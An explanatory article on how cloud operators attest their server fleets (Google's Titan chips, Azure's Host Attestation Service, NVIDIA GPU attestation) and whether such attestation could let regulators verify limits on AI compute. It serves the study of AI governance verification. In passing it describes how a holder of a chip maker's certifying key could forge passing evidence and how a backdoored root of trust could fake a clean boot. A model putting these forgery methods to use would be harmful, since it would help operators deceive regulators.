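# Operator-run fleet attestation and its limits as a model for regulator verification of AI clusters

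## How a cloud operator attests its own servers

Remote attestation is a protocol in which a computer sends signed statements about its hardware and software to a remote party, which checks them before trusting the computer. A bank's back end, for instance, might refuse to deal with a machine that fails the check. Cloud companies routinely run these checks on their own servers, a practice called fleet attestation. Azure has millions of servers. Each day it adds thousands and reboots, repairs or reinstalls thousands more, and Microsoft verifies each of these servers before letting it accept customers' work.

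Cloud operators attest their servers because attackers could tamper with the code that runs before the operating system. Someone who alters a server's firmware in the factory, in transit or during a repair gains control beneath most of the security tools that load later. Google designs its defenses against rogue insiders as well as outsiders who already have some access to its network.

People who work on AI agreements are interested in fleet attestation because an AI cluster is also a fleet of servers. If a cloud company can verify what its servers booted, perhaps a regulator could do the same for a cluster whose operator has promised to stay within some limit. Here, the operator is the organisation that owns or runs the servers, and a regulator is any outside authority, whether a national agency, a treaty body or another state's inspectors. How well attestation would work for a regulator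 depends on what each part of the system relies on when a company is checking itself.

### Measurements and hash chains

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one byte of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file that gives the same string. A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration, recorded before it runs. Anyone who knows the hash of the approved operating system kernel can compare it with a server's measurement to tell whether the server loaded that kernel.

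In a measured boot, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, because a program that measures itself can return whatever its author wants. Google counts four layers in its servers: the hardware root of trust, the boot firmware, the system software (a kernel or hypervisor) and the applications. A doctored kernel may take over everything above it, but the firmware records the kernel's hash before the kernel starts.

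Something has to stop that kernel from rewriting the record. In many servers the job falls to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps measurements in special registers. Software can read these registers but cannot set them to a value of its choosing. The only way to change one is an operation called "extend":

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If the register starts at zero and the server loads firmware f, bootloader b and kernel k, the register ends at H(H(H(0 ‖ f) ‖ b) ‖ k). That value depends on all three measurements and their order. The doctored kernel can extend the register further, but to restore the value of a clean boot it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen output, which is infeasible. *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of Arthur and Challener's guide to the TPM,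 explains that the hash is one-way so that nobody can remove a measurement.

The final value alone doesn't show what the machine measured, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of its measurements. A checker repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register. If the two match, nobody has dropped, altered or reordered an entry. Because this check detects tampering, the log can be stored on an unprotected disk.

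Nothing else measures the component at the bottom of the chain, which is called the root of trust. This small piece of hardware records measurements and signs them with a key unique to the device. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) architecture document on remote attestation, uses "roots of trust" for the components that somebody has to vouch for because the machine produces no evidence about them.

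### Device keys, certificates and nonces

The root of trust signs the register values with a private key that stays inside the chip, because anyone could forge an unsigned value sent over a network. The checker tests the signature with the matching public key, but it also needs to know that this key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one.

A checker usually confirms that a public key belongs to a given device by using a certificate, a signed statement linking the two. The maker's key signs the device's certificate, a more senior key signs the maker's certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that the checker already holds and accepts without further proof. This sequence is called the certificate chain.

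Google makes its own root of trust, a chip called Titan. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, new chips get their identity at a contractor's assembly and test plant, in a secure room with a camera in every corner and nobody inside. A handling machine powers up each chip, which then generates a secret with its own random number generator and burns it into its fuses. A provisioning device, which Google calls a Scribe, is connected to the chip but never receives the secret. It collects a record containing the public key derived from the secret, signs the record and uploads it to a Google registry. When a server later joins the production network, Google can look up its Titan's public key in the registry.

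To handle bugs in the root of trust's own firmware, Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* recommends that the device key certify a second key, which signs the measurements. This second key is specific to the chip's hardware identity and the firmware image it is running. Changing the firmware therefore changes the key, and the certificate identifies the firmware that the key belongs to. A chip running an old, vulnerable version can still sign measurements, but its signatures cannot pass as those of an updated chip.

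A server could also save a good signed answer on Monday and send it again on Friday, when it is running different software. To prevent this, the checker sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once, and the root of trust includes the nonce in what it signs. An answer containing Friday's nonce must have been signed after the checker sent that nonce. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the nonce shows only how recent the signature is, not the age of the signed measurements, which may come from a boot weeks earlier.

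### Who does what in RFC 9334

The IETF document gives the parties names that most later work has adopted. The attester is the machine that produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for example by sending the machine a job or refusing to.

Besides the evidence, the verifier needs a certificate from an endorser, usually the chip maker, confirming that the device's signing key is genuine. It also needs reference values, which are the measurements it should find. These come from a reference value provider, often the chip maker too. The verifier's owner writes the policy it needs for comparing the evidence with the reference values.

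In this scheme, evidence is the raw signed measurements, and an attestation result is the verifier's assessment of them, which may be just a yes or no. Birkholz and colleagues consider it convenient that a relying party working from results needs to trust only the verifier and can leave chip makers and firmware versions to someone else. However, that relying party does not see the measurements itself.

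The verifier's result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport" model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, much as an employer contacts a job applicant's former employer. The architecture also allows one organisation to hold several or all of the roles.

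It warns against reading too much into an endorsement. A certificate shows that a device is a genuine product of its maker, but not who owns it. A company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network can't rely on the certificate alone, because every healthy laptop of the same brand has an equally good one. Owners therefore sometimes run their own endorser, which covers only their devices. Google's registry of Titan chips serves roughly the same purpose.

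### One Google server

Servers used to have one root of trust, but many of Google's now have several, because a modern server is a collection of computers. The main processor has one root of trust, and a network card with its own processor may have another. Each root of trust measures its own part of the machine. In May 2024, Google published an unusually complete description of how it attests such machines.

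It starts well before any check. When staff assemble or repair a server, Google creates a hardware model of it, listing the roots of trust that ought to be inside. Google's control plane, the software that manages the fleet, also holds a list of the software assigned to the machine and of which root of trust should measure which piece. From these two inputs it derives an attestation policy, a signed list of what the machine must match. For every root of trust the policy gives:

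- the root certificate that its signatures must lead back to
- its globally unique hardware identity
- the firmware version it should be running
- the expected measurement for each boot stage it reports on
- a name for it and its physical position in the machine, which the repair systems use.

The policy is specific to one machine, so a server with a genuine chip will still fail attestation if that chip is not the one Google has on file for that machine.

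The control plane then stores the signed policy on the server it describes. The signature prevents the server from altering the policy, and storing it there lets the job scheduler, which assigns work, keep running when other services are down, without querying a database about every machine. The server could still withhold its new policy and present an old one that is also properly signed. Each policy therefore carries a revocation serial number, and every verifier keeps a local copy of the revocation list, which Google distributes across the fleet.

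Next the server powers on. According to Google, Titan then holds the main processor in reset, tests its own memory, checks and loads its own firmware, and reads the processor's boot firmware from the flash chip. It lets the processor start only if the signature on that boot firmware is valid. Each layer above then measures the next.

Before the scheduler gives the server any work, a remote verifier fetches the policy from the machine, checks the signature and looks up the serial number. It then challenges each root of trust with a nonce. A small management controller on the motherboard relays these challenges to the chips and returns the signed answers, but has no authority in the process. For each answer, the verifier checks that the signature leads back to the right certificate, that the answer comes from the right individual chip with the right firmware, that the nonce is the one just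 sent, and that the measurements match the policy.

If everything matches, the server receives short-lived credentials for its task, which a job needs to do anything meaningful with Google's networked services. If anything fails to match, the server gets no customer jobs and stays out of service until it passes. An alert also goes to the repair system, which tries to reinstall the server's software.

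### Attestation without a question

A second mechanism gives much the same assurance without anybody challenging the machine. Google's servers identify themselves to one another with machine credentials, each a key pair and a certificate from the company's internal certificate authority. A server without a working credential cannot communicate with the rest of the fleet. Google encrypts, or "seals", each credential so that the server's Titan chip will decrypt it only after the right software has booted.

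Google describes the procedure in five steps. The automation system starts a software update on a server and sends the intended versions to the credential system. The credential system requests a sealing key from the server's Titan that works only if the machine boots those versions. It compares the policy attached to the returned key with the intended versions and issues a credential if they match. It then encrypts the credential with the key. The encrypted credential is stored on the server's disk for the next boot.

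From then on, a server can open its credential only if it boots the intended software. Its use of the credential is therefore evidence to other machines that it booted correctly. Google calls this "a form of implicit attestation".

Sealing also lets Google retire bad software quickly. Suppose someone finds a vulnerability in kernel version A. Google releases version B, issues every machine a new credential that can be unsealed only under B, and revokes the old credentials. Any server still running A drops out of its cluster until it updates. Google can handle flaws in Titan's own firmware the same way. A Titan chip running firmware version X can obtain keys for version X and earlier versions, but not later ones, so Google seals the new credentials to the patched version, and chips with the old firmware cannot unseal them.

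Unlike in the explicit challenge, other machines receive no measurements here, only a working certificate. They depend on the credential system having sealed it to a sensible policy, which is a reasonable division of labour inside one company.

### Azure's Host Attestation Service

Microsoft built the same kind of gate with different components. Each Azure host has a TPM that records the boot in the chained registers described above. The host sends its boot log and a statement of compliance to the Host Attestation Service. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes a copy of this service in every Azure cluster, running in a locked-down environment alongside the other gatekeeper services for the boot process. The service checks the host's statement against an attestation policy, and a host that passes receives credentials that only it can unseal. This is close to what the IETF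 calls the passport model.

Microsoft's policy seems to differ in kind from Google's. Google's policy names individual chips and lists the expected measurement for each boot stage, while the examples Microsoft gives are mostly about security settings. Microsoft's service confirms that Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned boot software, is on and that its lists of trusted and revoked signatures are correct. It confirms that debugging is off, since a debugger can read memory freely. It also checks the code integrity policy, which defines the drivers and other privileged programs that the host may run after boot. Checking that policy at boot gives the service some control over software that loads hours later, provided the host keeps enforcing it.

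When an Azure host fails attestation, it loses all communication with the fleet and Microsoft opens an incident. Microsoft describes an investigation and a post-mortem before the host may return, whereas Google's repair system reinstalls first.

### How a GPU attests

Most of the computing power in an AI cluster sits in graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which now have their own roots of trust. NVIDIA's grew out of confidential computing, a set of techniques for keeping customers' data private from the operator of the machines they rent. The customer works in a confidential virtual machine, which runs entirely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated region whose contents the host's software cannot read and whose starting state the hardware can attest. Before sending secrets to the GPU, the virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine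 and in good order.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, pieces the procedure together from documentation and driver code.

As *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes it, every GPU has a device identity key fused into its silicon at the factory. At boot, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

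The verifier then checks the GPU's state. It sends a request containing a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes the nonce, as Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues explain in *ENCLAVEX* (2026). The report also contains 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and the card's firmware. The verifier uses those version numbers to download the matching reference integrity manifests, which are NVIDIA's signed lists of correct values, and compares them with the report record by record. If any record doesn't match, the check fails.

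The verifier can run locally or at NVIDIA, and according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, it makes the same comparison in both places. Either way, it outputs an attestation result in the IETF sense. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the result's fields, including whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched and which driver version was present. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the relying party checks signed reports from both the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of attestation has been verified.

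NVIDIA has since turned this into a fleet product called Fleet Intelligence. The service puts a small open-source agent on each server, collects evidence from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's remote verifier, which returns a pass or a fail. Operators can run the check daily or on demand. The service is free to owners of NVIDIA's data centre GPUs, but attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper chips.

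### What a regulator would want to know

A cloud operator checks that each server is the machine on file and is running the software assigned to it. A regulator usually starts instead from a rule about what an AI developer may train or deploy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) works out what checking such a rule involves, starting from an International Atomic Energy Agency framework. It covers only large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. Operators declare which clusters they own and what they use them for, and the regulator must then establish three things.

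A regulator needs to check three things. The first is accuracy, meaning that the operator really ran the training or service it declared. The second is compliance, because an honest declaration can still describe a breach, such as a deployment that lacks the required approval. The third is completeness, meaning that the checks cover every relevant machine and workload. Completeness fails if the operator runs undeclared work on a declared cluster or never declares a cluster at all. If the declared work complies and there is no other work, all of the operator's work complies.

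An operator who wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so Baker and colleagues think a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Later work often addresses only some of the parts. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses accuracy and undeclared work on declared clusters, but not compliance or hidden clusters.

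*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers a company that declares that its data centre of 10,000 GPUs only answers users' requests with certain approved models. For each job, the company logs that a server produced output Y from input X with model M at a stated time, using hashes in place of the data. Accuracy means that the log is true, compliance means that M is an approved model with its safeguards in place, and completeness means that the log accounts for nearly all of the computing power. The share left out must be small, because even 1% of the data centre can do a lot of computation. At 10^15 operations per second for each GPU, that 1% performs 10^17 operations per second. In about 100 days it would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on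 AI risk.

Whether fleet attestation can help a regulator depends on who fills each role: attester, verifier, relying party, endorser and reference value provider.

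## Who is checked, who checks and who loses from a false answer

Attestation schemes have the same roles, but different organisations can fill them. The table compares a cloud company checking its own fleet, a tenant (a customer who rents machines) checking the cloud, and a regulator checking an operator. A false pass means a machine passed a check it should have failed.

| Role | A cloud checks its own fleet | A tenant checks a cloud | A regulator checks an operator |
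|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The cloud's server | The cloud's server, running the tenant's virtual machine | The operator's server |
| Verifier | The cloud's attestation service | The tenant's software, or a service the tenant chooses to trust | The regulator, or a body it appoints |
| Relying party | The cloud's job scheduler and other servers | The tenant, deciding whether to send its data | The regulator, deciding whether the operator complies |
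| Endorser | Google, for its Titan chips; in other fleets, often the chip maker | The chip maker, such as AMD, Intel or NVIDIA | The same chip makers |
| Author of the policy | The cloud | The tenant | The regulator, using reference values from the chip maker and the operator |
| Who loses from a false pass | The cloud and its customers | The tenant | The public, or the other parties to a treaty; the operator gains |

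When Google checks its fleet, it fills every role. It designs the Titan chips and certifies their keys, writes the policies, runs the verifier and controls the scheduler that acts on the verdict. RFC 9334, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, allows the messages between combined roles to be function calls inside one system. Google could make any server pass by signing a policy that matched whatever the server was running. This matters little when Google is checking its own servers, because it would only be deceiving itself.

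A tenant is closer to a regulator's position, since someone else owns the machine. Gloria Z points out that an auditor could request the same attestation that a customer's software requests when it opens a session. Apple, WhatsApp and Google already run private AI services built around such checks. But a tenant running its own program knows what measurement to expect because it built the program, while a regulator has to judge software that the operator wrote. The tenant can also protect itself by not sending its data if the check fails.

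### When the owner wants a false pass

Even inside a cloud company, some people may want a false pass. Google considers the risk that an attacker will tap the wiring between a server's processor and its Titan chip to steal the decrypted credential, and it is helping to develop a standard defense. Such an attacker works against the company, so the guards, the cameras and most of the technicians help protect the attestation service.

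When a regulator does the checking, those guards and technicians work for the party under suspicion. An operator that has broken a rule benefits from a false pass, and it has the building, the machines and the staff to try for one. RFC 9334, an IETF document, says that a verifier may trust devices on the premises of the verifier's owner while distrusting devices that others own, because physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. A regulator doesn't own any of the machines it checks, so it lacks this reason to trust them.

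The severity of the conflict depends on the regulator. A national agency checking a company faces an opponent with limited means, and it can usually call on courts and police. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, addresses a much harder case in which a government and all its domestic companies collude to deceive the inspectors. It also assumes that the inspecting side may try to steal model weights, code and training data. A cloud operator can give its own verifier any access it needs, but an operator has good reasons to refuse a foreign inspector the same access.

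Commercial pressure will probably not close this gap. AI companies want to convince customers that their data is private, and Gloria Z expects some of the resulting tools to be useful to regulators. But the adversary in that market is a cloud provider that cuts corners, and a company gains little extra business by making its service withstand a state with its own intelligence agencies and influence over chip makers.

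### What a failing machine loses

Google can enforce its checks because each server needs credentials and jobs that Google can withhold. The penalty applies automatically, without proof that anyone meant to do wrong. If the failure was innocent, the server is only out of service for some time.

Suppose instead that a server in an AI developer's cluster fails a check by a regulator's verifier. The developer runs the certificate authority, the scheduler and the network, so the server still holds a credential the developer issued, and neighbouring servers still accept that credential. The training run continues unless the developer stops it.

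A regulator could try to recreate the dependence by putting a licence into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys several designs in which a small processor on the AI chip holds a signed licence that an authority must renew. In one, a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. That processor could block the AI chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update, which would be due perhaps every three months.

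These designs would give an outside authority something like Google's power over its own servers, but nobody has built them to the standard a treaty would need. They also raise a political problem that Google does not have, because whoever can withhold licences can switch off other countries' data centres. Ansari expects states that import their chips to resist this and rates remote disablement as politically speculative. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could hold the power jointly, but Ansari finds no detailed design for this.

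Until such chips exist, a regulator has to rely on penalties imposed outside the machine. A national agency might fine the operator, withdraw a permit or prosecute. The parties to a treaty might impose sanctions or stop observing their own limits. These penalties can be far more severe than a day out of service, but they are slower, and someone must first persuade a court or a council of states.

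### Whose key signs the certificate

Every pass depends on the endorser's certificate for the machine's key. Google endorses its own Titan chips and would be among the victims if somebody misused the certifying key, so it has a strong reason to guard that key.

A regulator that wants to attest commercial AI servers depends on the certifying keys of a few companies, chiefly AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of the technology to accept. Anyone who can use a maker's certifying key can produce convincing evidence without owning a chip. The forger generates a key pair on an ordinary computer and signs a certificate for it with the maker's key. When the regulator sends a nonce, the forger signs it together with the measurements the regulator expects. The evidence passes because the certificate chain ends at the right root, the nonce is fresh and the measurements match.

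AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all headquartered in California. Chinese inspectors checking an American cluster would be relying on companies that answer to the government under inspection. American inspectors checking NVIDIA chips in China would be more comfortable, but the Chinese operator might fear that Washington could fabricate a failing report. A European agency checking a European company would depend on firms with no obvious stake in the answer, though those firms would still answer to a foreign government. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on chip makers from one country.

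As chip production spreads, American inspectors could face this problem too. Ansari cites research that finds some Chinese-made chips approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Clusters built from such chips would have an endorser under Chinese jurisdiction, so American inspectors would rely on the other side's companies. The problem exists even if no maker has ever misused a key, because the regulator has no good way to find out whether one has.

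One partial remedy is for the regulator to keep its own list of device keys, as Google does for its Titan chips. The IETF's attestation architecture, RFC 9334, lets a verifier store individual devices' keys and accept no others, so a certificate created later for a nonexistent chip would fail. The regulator still needs a reason to trust each key when it adds it to the list. Under RFC 9334, it can either ask an endorser or analyse the security of that particular device. Asking the endorser means relying on the chip maker again, which may have generated the key and could have kept a copy.

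Chips might instead derive their identity from tiny, random differences in their silicon, using a circuit called a physically unclonable function. The maker would then not need to generate or store a secret. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats such circuits as a useful layer of defense but does not rely on them alone.

Control over the hardware can matter even when the certifying keys are safe. A state could alter individual chips in a laboratory, but Ansari considers this implausible for thousands of chips. The more serious danger is a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, because every chip in the production run would contain it. A compromised root of trust could respond to a secret signal by reporting a clean boot and signing the report with a genuine key.

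### Open designs and more than one signature

Open hardware is the usual reply to these worries. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for roots of trust, so engineers in any country can check the circuits for flaws or backdoors. Gloria Z notes that open chip designs have already reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. Petrie and colleagues want the processor that guards each AI chip to be fully open, with a supply chain that every relevant party can monitor to its own satisfaction. Ansari reports that the group suggests OpenTitan and Caliptra as starting points.

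With an open design, two rival states could examine the same blueprint instead of taking a company's word for what it contains. But they would also have to establish that the chip in the server matches the blueprint. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* casts doubt on whether they could. It cites a hardware backdoor that researchers made by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. The paper also cites three decades of nuclear arms control research that failed to produce mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips.

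The draft therefore recommends that researchers put much less effort into general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that rivals could both trust. Petrie and colleagues are more optimistic and are confident that some version of their design is feasible, although early versions may have to compromise on security. A root of trust is far simpler than a GPU, so rivals may agree on one long before they agree on the whole accelerator. But it would still sit inside a machine whose other chips have closed designs, and it can report only what it can observe of them.

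Opening the design also does not settle whether the certifying key can be trusted, because a design does not show who was present when the chip received its identity or whether anyone copied the secret. Inspectors from both sides could watch that step for chips bound for a monitored cluster, but this practice would take years to reach most machines. Ansari cites a published estimate that governance features on AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to deploy widely enough.

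Another reply is to require more than one signature. Gloria Z suggests using more keys to spread trust across several parties. For example, a server might carry roots of trust from two makers in different countries, and the regulator would accept its evidence only if both signatures were valid. If each maker had a 10% chance of helping the operator cheat, and those chances were independent, the chance that both would help would be 1%.

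Independence is hard to get, though, because two companies that design their own chips may use the same factory, which could tamper with both companies' chips. Few manufacturers can make leading-edge chips. TSMC dominates production, and Ansari names only Samsung and Intel as alternatives.

Two signatures also add little unless both roots of trust measure the same thing. In a Google server with several roots of trust, a valid signature from the network card does not confirm the main processor's report. For a GPU, the root of trust that measures the firmware is on the GPU itself. A second chip elsewhere in the server could sign a copy of the GPU's report, but the copy would contain only the GPU's own measurements. To corroborate them, the second maker's chip would have to measure the firmware independently as it loads, which would probably require NVIDIA's cooperation.

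In the working draft, each side instead uses a device it trusts. Both devices process the same data, and the system releases a result only if their outputs match. This avoids the need to find a chip that everyone trusts, but it requires installing new equipment in the operator's data centre.

### Opponents who cheat only when it is safe

A regulator that cannot make cheating impossible may still be able to make it not worth the risk. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) models opponents who can be deterred in this way, in a setting where parties who distrust one another want to compute something jointly from their private data. Earlier work usually assumed either that participants would follow the rules while trying to learn private data from the messages, or that they would do anything to cheat. The first assumption is often naive, and protocols that protect against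 the second kind of opponent are inefficient.

Aumann and Lindell proposed the concept of a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats. Under their definition, if a strategy has probability p of successfully cheating, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p, where ε is the deterrence factor. The required detection rate depends on p because a party that cheats in only one run in a hundred cannot be caught in half of all runs.

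One of their protocols uses random inspection to deter cheating. One party prepares several scrambled copies of a program. The other opens all but one of them at random, checks them and uses the remaining copy. If one of ten copies is bad, there is a one in ten chance that it is the unopened copy and goes undetected. Combined with a second safeguard of matching strength, three copies give a deterrence factor of 1/2 and ten give about 9/10. Complete protection against malicious parties would take far more resources.

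*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses the covert attacker model to describe rival nations that have agreed to restrain AI development. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that this model favours the inspector, because a covert attacker loses once anyone notices an attempt, whereas an openly hostile one can fail and try again.

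A simple calculation of expected value shows what the inspector needs. Let G be the operator's gain from cheating, L the penalty if it is caught, and d the probability of detection. The operator gains G with probability 1 − d and loses L with probability d. Cheating is a losing bet on average when:

dL > (1 − d)G

The penalty has to be larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than nine times the gain if the chance is 10%.

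This assumes that an operator loses its gain when it is caught. Aumann and Lindell treat that as a separate question, and observe that bank robbers would be harder to deter if they could keep the money. An operator caught after an illegal training run may well keep its gain, since a trained model is a file and is easy to copy. It then collects G whether or not it is caught, and the condition becomes dL > G, which is also the rule in the working draft. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain, and even certain detection fails to deter if the penalty is smaller than the gain. A regulator therefore does much better if it catches a forbidden run before the run has produced a useful model.

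The model is most convincing for a company under a national regulator, because the company's gain from cheating (G) is mostly commercial and a state can usually impose a larger loss. It is less convincing between great powers. A government that expects advanced AI to give it a decisive military advantage may value G above any penalty its rivals could impose, and might then cheat even if it would probably be caught.

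Catching a cheat is also not enough to impose a penalty. In the original model, the honest party knows that somebody cheated but may be unable to convince anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) added a certificate of cheating that the honest party can publish and outsiders can check. A dishonest party cannot forge a certificate to frame an innocent party.

A signed attestation report containing a forbidden measurement could play a similar role, since anyone with the chip maker's root certificate can verify the signature. But the accused operator could claim that the chip maker forged the report, and other states may find that plausible if the maker answers to the accusing government. So who controls the certifying key also affects the penalty.

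A regulator could also collect the penalty in advance. *Financially Backed Covert Security*, by Faust, Hazay and colleagues, describes protocols in which every party hands over a deposit before the computation begins. A judge returns the deposits of honest parties and destroys the deposit of any party proven to have cheated. The paper addresses the internet, where people can abandon a damaged reputation by creating a new identity. A large AI operator cannot do this so easily, but a deposit would still spare the regulator from collecting a fine from an unwilling company or state. The deposit would need to be very large to matter next to the value of a leading AI model, and both sides would have to accept the judge.

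Aumann and Lindell also require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party. This is hard to guarantee with servers, because they fail attestation for many innocent reasons.

### How many checks are enough

In this model, everything depends on the detection probability d. Suppose that a share f of an operator's declared machines is cheating, and that a check on a cheating machine exposes it with probability q. If the regulator picks a machine at random, it has a probability of f × q of finding a cheat. It finds nothing with probability 1 − fq. After n independent checks, the probability of having caught at least one cheating machine is:

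d = 1 − (1 − fq)^n

The operator must not know in advance which machines the regulator will pick, or it could move the forbidden work elsewhere.

In the next table, f is 1%, which is 100 machines in a fleet of 10,000. The last two columns show the penalty needed to deter cheating after 300 checks, as a multiple of the operator's gain.

| q | Chance of detection after 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Penalty needed if a caught operator loses its gain | Penalty needed if it keeps its gain |
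|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 | 0.05 × gain | 1.05 × gain |
| 0.5 | 78% | 598 | 0.29 × gain | 1.3 × gain |
| 0.05 | 14% | 5,990 | 6.2 × gain | 7.2 × gain |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |

The top row is encouraging for a regulator. The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so 300 perfect checks work as well on a million machines as on 10,000 if 1% are cheating in each case. An operator also gains little by cheating more slowly. If it uses a tenth as many machines to cheat, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding one, but the forbidden computation takes ten times as long. If the regulator carries out ten rounds of 300 checks in that time, the chance returns to 95%.

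Attestation also makes checks take little effort. A cloud operator can challenge every server it owns each day, so a regulator with similar access might not need to sample. The cloud model would transfer well if the number of checks were the only difficulty.

When Google checks its own servers, q may be high because Google wants the check to work. A regulator's q depends on how far the operator can tamper with the evidence, and an operator with physical access to its machines has ways to forge it. If forgery reduces q to 0, the formula gives zero however many checks the regulator runs.

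A low but positive q can also be misleading, because the formula treats the checks as independent. With q at 0.05 and 100 cheating machines, checking every machine once would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. But a forgery method that works on one server will probably work on every identical server. The working draft also warns that an attacker, here the operator, could rehearse in secret on a copy of the monitoring system and use only the methods that proved reliable.

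Suppose there is a 95% chance that the operator has a perfect forgery method and a 5% chance that it has none. The average q is still 0.05, but 300 checks now have just a 4.8% chance of detecting the cheating. Checking all 10,000 machines every day would raise that to 5%.

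## What a matching measurement tells an outsider

Suppose the operator's server has a genuine root of trust, the certificate chain is sound, and the signed measurements match the reference values. The regulator then knows which software the server loaded, but may still not know what that software does.

A measurement identifies software without showing what it does, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, calls "identity, not behavior". If someone plants a backdoor in a virtual machine's image before launch, the processor signs a correct measurement of the backdoored image, and the report the verifier receives contains no sign that anything is wrong.

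A match is more informative to Google than to a regulator because Google chose the software behind each hash. For Google, a match means that the machine booted what it intended. Google still cautions that attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software, and it has invested heavily in protecting its build pipeline. A regulator sees neither the pipeline nor the engineers' code reviews.

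An operator might declare that a cluster runs version 12 of its inference server, the program that answers users' requests, and supply that version's hash. A regulator that finds this hash on every machine learns only that the machines run whatever the operator calls version 12. The hashes would match even if version 12 also contained a training program. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that with proprietary software the verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running" and must trust the supplier of the reference value for everything else. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble described essentially the same problem in 2004.

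The match does tie the operator to one exact file. If inspectors later ask for version 12, the operator can't give them a cleaned-up copy, because the copy would have a different hash. But this only helps a regulator that can eventually examine the file.

### Reading the code

Somebody therefore has to review the source code, and WhatsApp's Private Processing service gives a rough idea of how much work that takes. The service runs AI features such as message summaries inside confidential virtual machines, so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, cannot read the messages. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the service before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review, with full access to source code, documentation and deployed machines. A second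 company, NCC Group, spent another 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*.

That comes to about 175 working days for one service. Even so, the Trail of Bits team did not review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers or comprehensively analyse the open-source software that ran the language models.

The labour costs little compared with an AI cluster. Disclosure is a bigger problem when the code is proprietary. Meta chose its own reviewers and could bind them to secrecy. A national agency could probably copy that arrangement by law, but under a treaty a developer would be showing its training methods to people who work for a rival state.

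### Connecting the source to the hash

Reviewing source code helps only if the server runs a program built from that code. The simplest proof is a reproducible build, in which the same source, compiler and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. The regulator compiles its own copy and compares the hashes.

Outsiders can rarely reproduce a deployment's reference measurement from its source code today. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch et al., 2026) examined 115 deployments of trusted execution environments, of which only 27 offered both source code and a reference measurement. The researchers reproduced the measurement for ten of those, seven from public instructions and three with information from the developers. The sample includes academic prototypes, whose developers had little reason to make them reproducible, but the success rate is still only 12% without them.

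The causes of mismatched hashes were often mundane. A Microsoft framework produced the right hash only after its developers supplied the folder path used in the official build. Two other projects generated a new certificate during each build, which changed the hash. Tools that fix every software dependency in advance seemed to help. Three of the seven non-academic projects using them were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no stated build system. Those numbers are small, but a regulator could reasonably make reproducible builds a condition of a licence. Developers would have to change their habits, since ten of the 12 whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed did not prioritise reproducibility.

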